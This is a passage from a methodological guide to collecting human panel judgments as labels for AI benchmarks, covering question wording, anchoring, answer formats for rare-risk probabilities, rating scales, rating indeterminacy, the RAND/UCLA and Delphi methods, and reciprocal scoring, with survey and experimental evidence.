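One of the LEAP report's authors replied in a personal capacity. The question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covers any future with less progress than that scenario describes, and the author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author argued that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.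 The author agreed that the institute should add the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

The reply deals with the logic of the options but not with anchoring, which can affect even people who understand the options. The critic's evidence doesn't establish anchoring either. The critic pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect such household robots until mid-2032. That suggests the slow scenario was too ambitious on one point, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed anyone's answer, since a scenario can anchor people or fail to whether or not it is accurate.

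In the exchange, a defender of the question said its results did not look biased. The critic answered that measuring the size of a bias takes at least two versions of the question. The author said LEAP was including tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them.

A suitable test would be to give a random half of the panel a fourth option, "little or no progress beyond 2025". Some of the 28% for "slow" should move to the new option even without anchoring, because "slow" already included those futures. Changes in the 49% for "moderate" and the 23% for "rapid" would be more informative. If these figures stay about the same, the missing option did little harm. If they fall, that would suggest the original options had pushed forecasts upwards, but people also tend to give some weight to every option they see, so the fourth could attract answers for that reason alone.

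### What older split-ballot tests found

Pollsters were testing the effects of question wording long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In 1940, Elmo Roper's polling organisation asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and a matched sample whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported the results in *Experiments in Wording Questions: II* (1941). In the first sample, 62% said the country should not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second said it should forbid them, although the two policies are the same in practice.

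Among people with an opinion, 75% opposed the speeches when asked the "allow" version and 54% when asked the "forbid" version, so a majority label would be the same for both. But under the earlier rule that flags any yes-or-no item on which no more than 70% agree, only the "forbid" version counts as divided. Wording can therefore affect whether a question is treated as contested, as well as its label.

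Earlier questions can have an even larger effect. In a 1948 survey, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it. 36% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should let American reporters do the same. The majority answer changed from no to yes, though the question's wording was the same. Many people apparently felt that they should grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own.

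Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found shares of 55% and 75%, which they published in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). The effect of the order had shrunk from 37 points to 20, so an evaluator should not use an old experiment to correct a new label.

Panels that rate AI answers usually see many items in one sitting, so the order of the items can affect their ratings. A mildly partisan answer may look neutral right after a strongly partisan one. If every rater sees the items in the same order, this effect distorts the labels of the same items each time. Shuffling the items separately for each rater spreads the effect across items. When one question would make people think about another, as the questions on surgeons and truck drivers may have done, it is safer to ask the general question first or to ask different people each question.

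### Testing the wording before using it

The cheapest way to test the wording is to interview about ten people similar to the future panelists. Each person answers the question aloud and then explains what they took it to mean. The interviewer follows up on likely misreadings, such as "Were you thinking of what machines could do, or of what employers will have done?" Asking only whether the question was clear is not enough, because people who misread a question usually think it was clear.

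Without interviews, an evaluator may not notice that people misread a question until the data are in. The 2023 survey asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much funding, computing or other input. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question, but by then it was too late to ask them.

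Ten interviews can uncover a misreading, but they can't show how common it is or how far it moves the median. To measure that, the evaluator needs to randomly assign panelists two or more wordings that a careful person might have chosen. Ideally, only one feature should change at a time. If a question names two sides, half of the panel should see them in the opposite order. When the panel includes distinct groups, such as supporters of different parties, the evaluator should randomise within each group so that every version gets the same mix.

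The test also needs enough people. If ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, about 400 people per version give a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point difference between two medians. Few evaluators can afford to hire that many for every item. They can instead test the versions across the whole benchmark, with fewer raters per item, and average the differences. This will reveal a wording that shifts ratings in the same direction on most items, but it may miss one that distorts only a few. Evaluators should also compare the full sets of ratings, because on a whole-number scale both medians can be 5 even when the wording has changed many of the ratings.

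If the versions give similar results, the evaluator can combine them. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of the respondents an extra example about bias in AI systems. The example made no difference to the answers, so they pooled the two halves.

If the results differ and the interviews show that people understood the versions differently, each version should become a separate item. If people understood them the same way, the difference is a framing effect, and the evaluator usually can't tell which median is better. The evaluator should then score every system against both medians, as with two rival panels, and flag any item on which the choice of median changes which system does better.

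Combining the versions gives a single number, but that number depends on which wordings the evaluator happened to include. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the tasks and occupations questions from 2023 and arrives at a 50% date of 2073. Neither question alone had produced a date within 25 years of that. Anyone using a pooled figure needs to know what went into it, so the evaluator should publish each version's full text, the questions that came before it, the number of people who answered it and its median.

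## Choosing the answer format

The answer format can change a label much more than the wording of the question can. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

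| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An AI system that estimated a 0.1% chance of extinction from any cause would be 50 times too low if the label were 5% and 15,000 times too high if it were 1 in 15 million.

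Converting percentages to odds does not explain the gap. Suppose three people give 10%, 1% and 0.0001%, or 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The median is the same in both forms, 1% or 1 in 100. (The means would differ, since the percentages average 3.7% while the X values in "1 in X" average 333,370.) The graduates must have given different answers, and the institute had changed two things at once.

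One change was the format, from percentages to odds. Most percentages that people meet in daily life lie between about 5 and 95, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% and feel that this is a low number. People meet odds mostly in lotteries and freak accidents, where one in a million is an ordinary figure. The other change was the list of examples, which may have taught people what very small probabilities look like, or may just have drawn their answers towards the rare events on it.

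Readers commenting on the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One expected odds to lower the estimates even with few examples. Another suspected that the examples were responsible, and proposed comparing percentages accompanied by rare events with odds accompanied by common ones, such as a die landing on 5. A complete test needs four randomly assigned versions, covering each format with and without the rare examples. It should also use new people, because the graduates had already answered the question. To find out whether the examples improve people's understanding or only pull their answers toward the listed odds, the evaluator could give some people a list that stops at 1 in 10,000. If their median rises by a similar factor, they are probably taking their answers from the list.

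It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff but that it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If answering in odds cut the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 10,000, they would be far less affected than the public, but the label would still drop to about 1 in 330,000. The superforecasters' data give some support to the employee's view, since many of them wrote fractions of a percent unprompted. The institute had a project on forecasting low probabilities under way at the time, but nobody seems to have published a test that separates the effect of the format from that of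 the examples, or one that repeats the comparison with experts.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes stayed fairly stable when the format changed, at 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. These are ratios of medians, so they don't show how any one person divided up the risk, but they suggest that a public panel may be more useful for comparing rare risks than for estimating any one of them.

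### Familiar numbers

Percentages can cause problems even when they are the only format used. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, more than seven times the graduates' 2%. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 people in the United States, found medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years.

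Someone who writes a round answer like 5% may mean anything from 3% to 7%, and the median of such answers is also imprecise. A label of 5% is therefore weak evidence that a system answering 4% is wrong.

Rounding can distort the label more when events are rare. If the form accepts only whole percentages, panelists who all believe the probability is 0.3% have to enter 0% or 1%. The label will then be either 0%, which means the event is impossible, or 1%, which is more than three times what anyone believes. The form should accept decimals, and its instructions should mention this. It also helps to show panelists each percentage as a frequency, or the reverse ("0.3% is about 1 in 333"), and let them change their answer, which catches misplaced decimal points.

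### Rating scales

Slant, quality and helpfulness have no natural unit, so panels usually rate them on a numbered scale. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had people rate shops and restaurants on scales with between 2 and 101 points. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively badly on several measures of reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven points, but with more than ten, people were less likely to give the same ratings a second time. Seven or nine points is a reasonable choice for a panel median, which can be no finer than the scale unless it falls between two points.

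The numbers on a rating scale can change its meaning. In *Rating Scales: Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (1991), Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues asked Germans how successful they had been in life. Both versions of the scale had eleven points and the same words at each end, but one ran from 0 to 10 and the other from −5 to 5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people placed themselves at the midpoint or below, compared with 13% on the −5 to 5 scale. Apparently, people took a negative number to mean failure and not just a lack of success.

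It is safer to label the nine-point slant scale with words ("far left", "clearly left", "slightly left", "no slant" and so on) and show raters no numbers. Numbering the scale from −4 to 4 would make it obvious that the middle means no slant, but it would also put a minus sign on one side of politics.

A scale without a midpoint forces raters to take a side. That may be acceptable if the evaluator only wants to know which way an answer leans, but a rater who sees no slant can't say so. If the scale has a midpoint, raters may choose it for different reasons. One may find the answer balanced, another may find it left-wing in one paragraph and right-wing in the next, and a third may have no idea. The midpoint's label should say that the answer is balanced, and raters who have no idea need a separate option such as "I can't judge this".

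Suppose 101 people are asked to rate an answer on a scale whose midpoint, 5, means "no slant", and 40 of them can't judge it. Of the other 61, fifteen rate it 5, sixteen rate it 6 and thirty rate it 7, so their median is 6. If the form has no "can't judge" option and the 40 all choose 5, then 55 of the 101 ratings are 5s and the label becomes "no slant".

A "don't know" option is meant for panelists who can't answer, but others can use it to avoid thinking. When anyone chooses it, the label reflects only the judgments of those who felt able to answer, so the evaluator should publish the share who chose it. Forecasting questions are usually better without the option, because a panelist who knows little can show that by giving a wide range.

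### What the median means when the steps are unequal

Nobody knows whether the step from 5 to 6 on a slant scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9. This affects the mean but mostly not the median. Suppose the top of the scale is so far out that the 9 in the earlier example of eleven ratings should count as 20. The mean rises from 5.36 to 6.36, while the median is still 5. With an odd number of raters, the median is the middle person's rating under any renumbering that keeps the points in order, so it doesn't depend on the distances between them.

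When a panel has an even number of members, evaluators usually average the two middle ratings, which assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. If the middle ratings are 4 ("slightly left") and 6 ("slightly right"), labeling the item 5 ("no slant") assumes that "no slant" lies halfway between them. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by using an odd number of panelists or by reporting both middle ratings.

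Using the median still requires raters to mean roughly the same thing by each point on the scale, and they may not. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah say that a popular remedy often works badly because it assumes a simple pattern, such as a rater always being too harsh by a fixed amount, while people's actual habits are much more complicated. If one group of raters uses 8 for anything they dislike and another saves it for propaganda, the median depends on how many of each are on the panel.

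Asking raters to rank several answers by slant avoids the differences in how they use numerical scales. But a ranking doesn't show how far any answer is from neutral. The most right-leaning of five answers may still be well left of center, so an evaluator who needs to know whether a chatbot is neutral can't rely on rankings alone.

### When one person would accept several answers

A rater who gives a 4 may think that a 5 would have been just as good. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater can find more than one rating reasonable for the same item. This differs from disagreement between raters. If a panel splits between "toxic" and "not toxic", its members may hold firm opposing views, or they may all have been willing to accept either answer and had to pick one.

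An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces the problem to two sources. An item can be ambiguous, as when a comment might be sarcastic and the rater can't see the surrounding conversation, or a concept can be vague, as when the instructions don't define "stereotype". More context resolves the ambiguity. A definition can resolve the vagueness, but it isn't always appropriate. If the label should record what ordinary readers call toxic, a strict definition replaces their concept with the evaluator's.

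Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which each rater must select exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers acceptable. In the March 2025 version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they write the relation between the two as

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ gives the share of raters who hold each response set (the options a rater finds acceptable), E describes the errors they make in reporting it, and F gives the chance that a rater with a given set will pick each option when allowed only one. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. The paper proves that even without any errors, an evaluator who knows only O can't recover θ unless the task is fully specified, which in effect means that each rater finds just one option acceptable.

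A small example shows what gets lost. A panel rates a comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Ten percent accept only "toxic", 10% accept only "not toxic" and 80% accept both. When forced to choose, those who accept both say "toxic" a quarter of the time. The forced-choice result is then 10% + 0.25 × 80%, or 30% toxic. An evaluator wants an LLM judge that matches this panel and runs two candidates many times on the same comment:

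| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Says "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 10% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Judge A | 10% | 10% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Forced choices can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge. For example, Judge A might hold exactly the same views as the panel but break ties the other way, while Judge B gives the panel's answers but treats every question as certain. Judge B would then get a perfect score and Judge A a poor one.

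Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using nine commercial language models and eleven real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, and an evaluator couldn't tell from forced-choice data whether a task was badly affected. The March 2025 version also proves that two measures of a judge's performance are guaranteed to rank judges identically only if one always rises with the other. A forced-choice measure and a response-set measure generally don't meet that condition.

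An evaluator who already has forced-choice data can at least check how fragile a label is. Guerdan and colleagues use a parameter β for the chance that someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the example, 30% of the panel said "toxic" and 70% did not, so the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.30 + 0.70β. It reaches one half when β is about 0.29. If β could plausibly be higher than that, the evaluator should go back to some of the raters and ask. (In the example it is 60 / 70, or 0.86.)

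For new data, it is best to ask about each option separately, because an unticked box can mean either that the rater rejected the option or never considered it. On a slant scale, raters can give the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, then the one they think fits best. The median of the best ratings is the usual label, and the medians of the lowest and highest show how far an answer can be from that label and still be acceptable. If these are 4 and 6, a system that answers 4 when the label is 5 has hardly made a mistake. The extra questions take time, so an evaluator with a large benchmark may want to try them on a sample of items first and keep forced choice wherever nearly everyone accepts only one answer.

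### Probabilities or quantiles

For forecasts of a date or a quantity, the evaluator can use either a probability format or a quantile format. In the probability format, the evaluator divides the range into bins and asks how likely each one is. In the quantile format, the evaluator fixes the probabilities and asks for the values. For example, the evaluator might ask for the exchange rate that the actual rate has a 25% chance of falling at or below.

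*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, compared the probability and quantile formats with 1,147 people recruited online. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in rubles on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, people spread 100 points over five bins, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the quantile format, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates.

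People's accuracy in the first survey better predicted their accuracy in the fifth when they gave quantiles than when they gave probabilities. The correlation was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Within a single form, people who did well on some questions were also more likely to do well on the others when the form asked for quantiles. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.54 and 0.76 for the quantile forms and between 0.06 and 0.56 for the probability forms.

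Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the two formats needed different accuracy scores. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the score for probabilities distinguished poorly between people when the outcome was unsurprising. When the outcome was surprising, a bad forecaster who had put all their probability on an unlikely bin could get a perfect score. In the quantile format, some people gave their five values in reverse order, or gave values that rose and then fell as if they were drawing a bell curve. A form that rejects values out of order would catch both errors.

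The poster is good evidence for using quantiles to find skilled forecasters, who might then form a panel, but it doesn't show that the median of a panel's quantile answers is closer to the truth. The choice of format can change the label, as it did when the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some people for years and others for probabilities.

Older experiments also give a reason to prefer probabilities for some purposes. *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999) found that people were less overconfident when they judged how likely a given interval was than when they had to produce an interval themselves. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that asking for each end of the interval in a separate question reduced the problem modestly. This overconfidence makes a person's range too narrow but doesn't necessarily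 move its middle, so it matters a lot if the evaluator wants to publish a range, and less if the label is the median of the panel's 50% values.

Quantiles are more practical for that label because each person states their 50% value directly. With bins, the evaluator has to work it out. Someone who gives 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the five ruble bins has put 30% below 85 and 70% below 90, so their 50% value is about 87.5 if they would spread the middle 40% evenly. If someone puts 60% on "95 or more", the evaluator knows only that their 50% value is above 95. If more than half of the panel does this, the label can only be "at least 95".

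### Matching the format to the question

These are starting points for a pilot, and some are better supported than others. The advice on very rare events is based mainly on one survey of the public.

| Kind of question | Format to try first | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could easily go either way | Percentage | Accept decimals |
| A very rare event | Percentage for a random half, "1 in X" for the other half | Give both halves the same examples, or none, and publish both medians |
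| Which of several rare risks is largest | Ranking, or shares of the total risk | Don't turn the result into a probability |
| A date or a quantity | Values at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% | Reject values out of order |
| How likely a quantity is to pass a fixed threshold | Percentage for that threshold | Ask about it directly instead of deriving it from quantiles |
| Slant or quality | Seven or nine points with words for each | Define the midpoint and add "I can't judge this" |
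| A category that may have several acceptable answers | Yes or no for each option, then the best one | Keep the full response sets |

For a very rare event, people may find it easier to choose a range first, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then a figure within it. The list of ranges should extend well beyond any answer the evaluator expects, because the ends of the list can also anchor people's answers.

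As with the wording, the AI system should get the same format, examples and options as the panel, including any "I can't judge this".

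## Collecting the judgments

Suppose eleven doctors rate from 1 to 9 whether a patient should receive a certain drug, and ten of them give it an 8. The eleventh has just read a report that the drug reacts badly with something else the patient takes, and gives it a 2. The median is still 8, because one low rating in eleven can't move it, even if only that doctor knows about the reaction. If the doctors talk before they answer, all eleven may give a 2, and the label will be better. But if the eleventh doctor is a respected professor who misread the report, the others could adopt the mistake and give a 2 as well.

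For a proxy label, each person's answer can be written as

answer = truth + shared error + individual error.

When people answer alone, their individual errors tend to fall on both sides of zero, so the median of a large panel settles near the truth plus any error the panelists share. Answering alone doesn't reduce the shared error, which can be large even among people who have never met, because they may have trained at similar hospitals or read the same news. Discussion can shrink it if one panelist has information the others lack, or enlarge it if one persuades the others of a mistake. Either way, discussion usually brings the answers closer together, so close agreement afterward is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement among people who answered separately.

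For an opinion label, discussion changes the opinions the evaluator wants to measure. People who read a chatbot's answer judge its slant without discussing it first, so the raters who stand in for them should work alone. For a proxy label, it makes sense to collect private answers, let the panel exchange evidence, and then collect private answers again. The second set may hardly differ from the first, as happened when superforecasters and experts spent four months discussing human extinction.

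### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Medicine has a standard procedure of this kind. The research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it in the mid-1980s to measure how often patients had operations they didn't need or missed ones they did. Clinical trials often couldn't settle the matter, because they didn't exist or covered too few kinds of patient. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

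1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of specific cases, such as a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries and a low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 cases to more than 3,000, though anything above 2,000 is hard to manage.
2. Each panel member receives the review, the cases and a set of definitions, and rates every case at home. A 1 means that the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. Cost doesn't count.
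3. The panel meets for a day or two with a moderator. Each member has a sheet with their own ratings and the distribution of everyone's. They concentrate on the cases where they disagree, and can rewrite a case or a definition that caused confusion.
4. Each member rates every case again, individually.
5. The researchers classify each case by the median of the second ratings. A median of 1 to 3 makes the procedure inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the case is uncertain whatever its median.

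The panel meets to remove disagreements caused by tiredness or misreading, so that any remaining split reflects a real difference of clinical opinion. Nobody presses the members to reach a consensus.

Fitch and colleagues describe disagreement as ratings that form two camps or spread across the whole scale, and note that researchers have defined it in several ways. Under a common definition, a panel of 8 to 10 people disagrees if at least three members rate the case 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The minimum at each end rises to four for panels of 11 to 13 and five for 14 to 16.

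Suppose eleven ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, but four people are at the low end and seven at the high end, so the case is rated uncertain. If the person who gave a 3 had given a 4, the case would be rated appropriate. A disagreement rule stops a bare majority from deciding a divided case, but a one-point change in one person's rating can change the result, which is another reason to publish the individual ratings.

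An answer key shouldn't copy the method's use of a rating of 5 to mean either that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the rater can't judge. An "uncertain" label may then mean that the panel thinks the harms and benefits are about equal, that it doesn't know, or that its members disagree. A system that says the harms and benefits are about equal gives the panel's answer only in the first case. The separate "I can't judge this" option recommended for slant ratings would help here too, and the evaluator should record why each item was labeled uncertain.

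The evidence review gives every panelist the same information, which makes the discussion more useful. It also creates a new source of shared error, because panelists may all overlook a study that the review omits. Nor can a review fill gaps in the research itself. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three panels judging hysterectomy agreed with one another less than three similar panels judging heart surgery, which had better trials.

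### Eleven clinicians and 107 cases

*Urinary Retention Evaluation and Catheterization Algorithm for Adult Inpatients* (Chrouser, Fowler et al., 2024) describes how eleven clinicians used the method in 2015 to decide when a hospital patient who can't pass urine needs a catheter. The researchers selected 26 articles for the panel to read. The panelists rated the cases alone, clarified them in a conference call, and then met in person to discuss and re-rate 107 of them. A case was classed as uncertain if it received four or more ratings at each end of the scale.

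Some of the cases concerned the volume of urine that a scan finds in the bladder. The panel considered an intermittent catheter, which drains the bladder and comes straight out, and an indwelling one, which stays in overnight:

| Catheter and patient | Inappropriate (mL) | Uncertain (mL) | Appropriate (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent, with symptoms | Under 100 | 100–299 | 300 or more |
| Indwelling, with symptoms | Under 300 | 300–399 | 400 or more |
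| Either kind, without symptoms | Under 400 | 400–499 | 500 or more |

The labels form a sensible pattern. They never move back towards "inappropriate" as the volume rises, and patients with symptoms qualify for a catheter at lower volumes than patients without. Careless raters would probably have produced some reversals. The pattern can't show that 300 mL is the right threshold, because a panel can be consistently too cautious.

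The researchers turned these labels into a flowchart but found that it had little clinical use, because it gave wide ranges and no advice on uncertain cases. They replaced the ranges with cut-offs that matched practice at their institution and stayed within what the panel had accepted. They revised the flowchart again after interviews with 33 clinicians, many of whom wanted one number and one action. The final version sets the threshold at more than 300 mL for patients with symptoms and more than 500 mL for those without.

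The flowchart was a reasonable way to help nurses on a ward, but it would make a misleading answer key. An AI system that recommended a catheter for a patient with 450 mL and no symptoms would be marked wrong, although the panel had rated that case uncertain. The evaluator should take the label from the panel's ratings, not from a guideline later written from them.

Some organisations use a stricter rule. The European knee surgery and sports medicine society ESSKA follows the RAND/UCLA method for treatment decisions, but its procedure for other consensus statements lets one person block approval. Under the rule described in *ESSKA consensus initiative* (Beaufils, Dejour and colleagues, 2023), a statement counts as appropriate in the first round only if its median is at least 7 and nobody has rated it below 5. Ratings of 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 have a median of 8 and would pass the RAND/UCLA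 rule, but they fail this one. A veto may suit a society that wants all its members to follow the advice, but in a benchmark it lets one unusual rater overrule the rest of the panel, which Galton wanted the median to prevent.

### How Delphi differs

The RAND/UCLA method is a modified form of Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s to forecast political, military, technological and economic change. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send them a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers converge or stop changing much. In the classic version, the experts never meet.

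| | Classic Delphi | RAND/UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between members | Anonymous summaries | Summaries, then a meeting |
| Rounds | Until answers converge or settle | Two |
| Remaining disagreement | May prompt another round | Makes the case uncertain |

Anonymity stops panel members from deferring to the most senior member, but they can still defer to the group. Someone who answered 3 and learns that the median is 7 may move to 6 because of a good argument or because they dislike standing out. The organisers see a 6 either way, so convergence is poor evidence that the answers have improved. Sending back people's reasons along with their numbers, as Beaufils and colleagues describe, at least gives the panel arguments to consider besides the median.

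Delphi's developers avoided meetings because they feared that a face-to-face group would be biased. Fitch and colleagues reply that a good moderator can largely control this bias, citing experience with their method and research on groups. But a benchmark's users can't easily judge how good the moderator was. Publishing the medians from before and after the meeting would show them how much each label changed. The evaluator would need items with known answers to check whether those changes were towards the truth.

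The two methods also suit different budgets. *Quality and safety of medication use in primary care* (Dreischulte, Grant and colleagues, 2012) used both in one project. Ten experts spent a day discussing 389 proposed criteria for good and risky prescribing, and reached a clear verdict on 318 of them in their second ratings. The team then e-mailed a separate panel of 26 British clinicians to ask which of 47 topics deserved priority, and 11 came out as high priority. The panels answered different questions, so the project doesn't show which method is more accurate. It does suggest using a meeting for technical questions that people may misunderstand, and e-mail to get a wider range of opinions on simpler ones. RAND publishes a manual with a checklist for judging the quality of a finished Delphi study.

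### Rewarding care when no answer will arrive

Panelists who rate hundreds of items may stop thinking about them. When the answer will soon be known, as with next month's oil price, the organiser can discourage this by paying the panelists who come closest. That isn't possible for counterfactuals, which can't be checked, or for forecasts about 2100, which can't be checked in time to pay the panel.

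*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people for predicting one another's judgments. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to research the question too.

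In the paper's model, the unknown true value is θ. A forecaster puts in effort e, at a cost C(e), and receives an estimate of θ that is right on average, with a variance of 1/e. She then submits a forecast f. If the average of everyone's forecasts is f̄, her payoff is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. (The model uses the average for convenience, while the studies used the median so that a few extreme forecasts couldn't distort the target.) Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to submit:

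f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π).

The paper leaves out the division by α + π, which is correct only if the two weights add up to 1.

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased and nobody has special knowledge of the others. The forecaster's own finding is therefore her best guess of both θ and f̄, so she does best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize leads her to put in more effort. If each unit of effort costs c, her best amount of effort is √((α + π) / c), so quadrupling α + π doubles the effort and halves the variance of each person's estimate.

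The argument fails if she expects the others to be wrong. Suppose she believes that a disease will kill 300,000 people but expects the other forecasts to average 200,000. With α = 1 and π = 3, her best forecast is (300,000 + 3 × 200,000) / 4, or 225,000. A larger prize would move her forecast further from her own belief. The method also can't correct a bias that nobody notices. If everyone's information is too low by the same amount, their forecasts will all be too low, but they will still collect their prizes because the forecasts match.

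### Agreeing on a lazy answer

Karger and colleagues concede that the forecasters might also agree without doing the work. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Once they all give the same number, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. All three numbers are therefore equilibria, and the prize by itself doesn't reward the modelled answer more than the other two.

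The paper's solution is to include someone who always models the problem seriously. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will do this, and expect anyone who does to reach the same figure, they can win only by doing it too.

This works because the prize in the example requires everyone to match. The version that Karger and colleagues recommend for real use rewards closeness to the other team's median, which one careful person in a team of twelve can barely move. Under that rule, forecasters need to expect around half of the other team to be careful. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who have already shown that they are careful. An evaluator who used reciprocal scoring with anonymous crowd workers on both sides would have little protection against both teams settling on the same lazy answer.

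People may also ignore good evidence because they think the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds the article must share it and convince the others to move the team's median, so the teams need good internal discussion. To prevent cheating between friends on opposite teams, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous or using more than two teams. They also suggest prizes for well-argued written reasons, which outside judges can assess without knowing the answer.

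### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they recruited people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, and the second could win $100 for coming close to a panel of superforecasters. The control group was entered in a lottery for the same prizes regardless of their answers. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also competed on accuracy.

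The main measure was the squared distance between a person's 50th-percentile estimate and the outcome, put on a common scale across the ten questions. A score of zero is the control group's mean, and lower scores are better. A second measure used all five of each person's estimates, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

| Group | People | Median error, 50% estimate | Median error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
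|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Accuracy scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as accuracy scoring (p = 0.40) and better than no scoring (p = 0.001). A p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove the two methods are equal. The group means, which are more sensitive to very bad forecasts, were −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and −0.18 for accuracy scoring, so reciprocal scoring may be modestly worse.

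On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did worse than accuracy scoring (p = 0.03), but this may not mean that its forecasts were worse. The measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five estimates, so it favours narrow ranges. Someone could improve their expected score by entering their central estimate five times, even if they were very unsure of it. Based on the medians for each question, the accuracy group's range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two.

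The comparison with the control group probably overstates the benefit of both kinds of scoring. The control group read instructions to answer as they would if they were "talking with friends", while the other groups read that they might qualify as superforecasters. Some of the gap may come from the instructions rather than the scoring rule.

The reciprocal group also had an unusually good panel to predict, made up of superforecasters. Its instructions said that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict a respected panel as to predict an outcome three or four weeks away. Two ordinary panels predicting each other might do worse, and nobody has tested the method on outcomes decades away.

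### Estimating what a policy would have done

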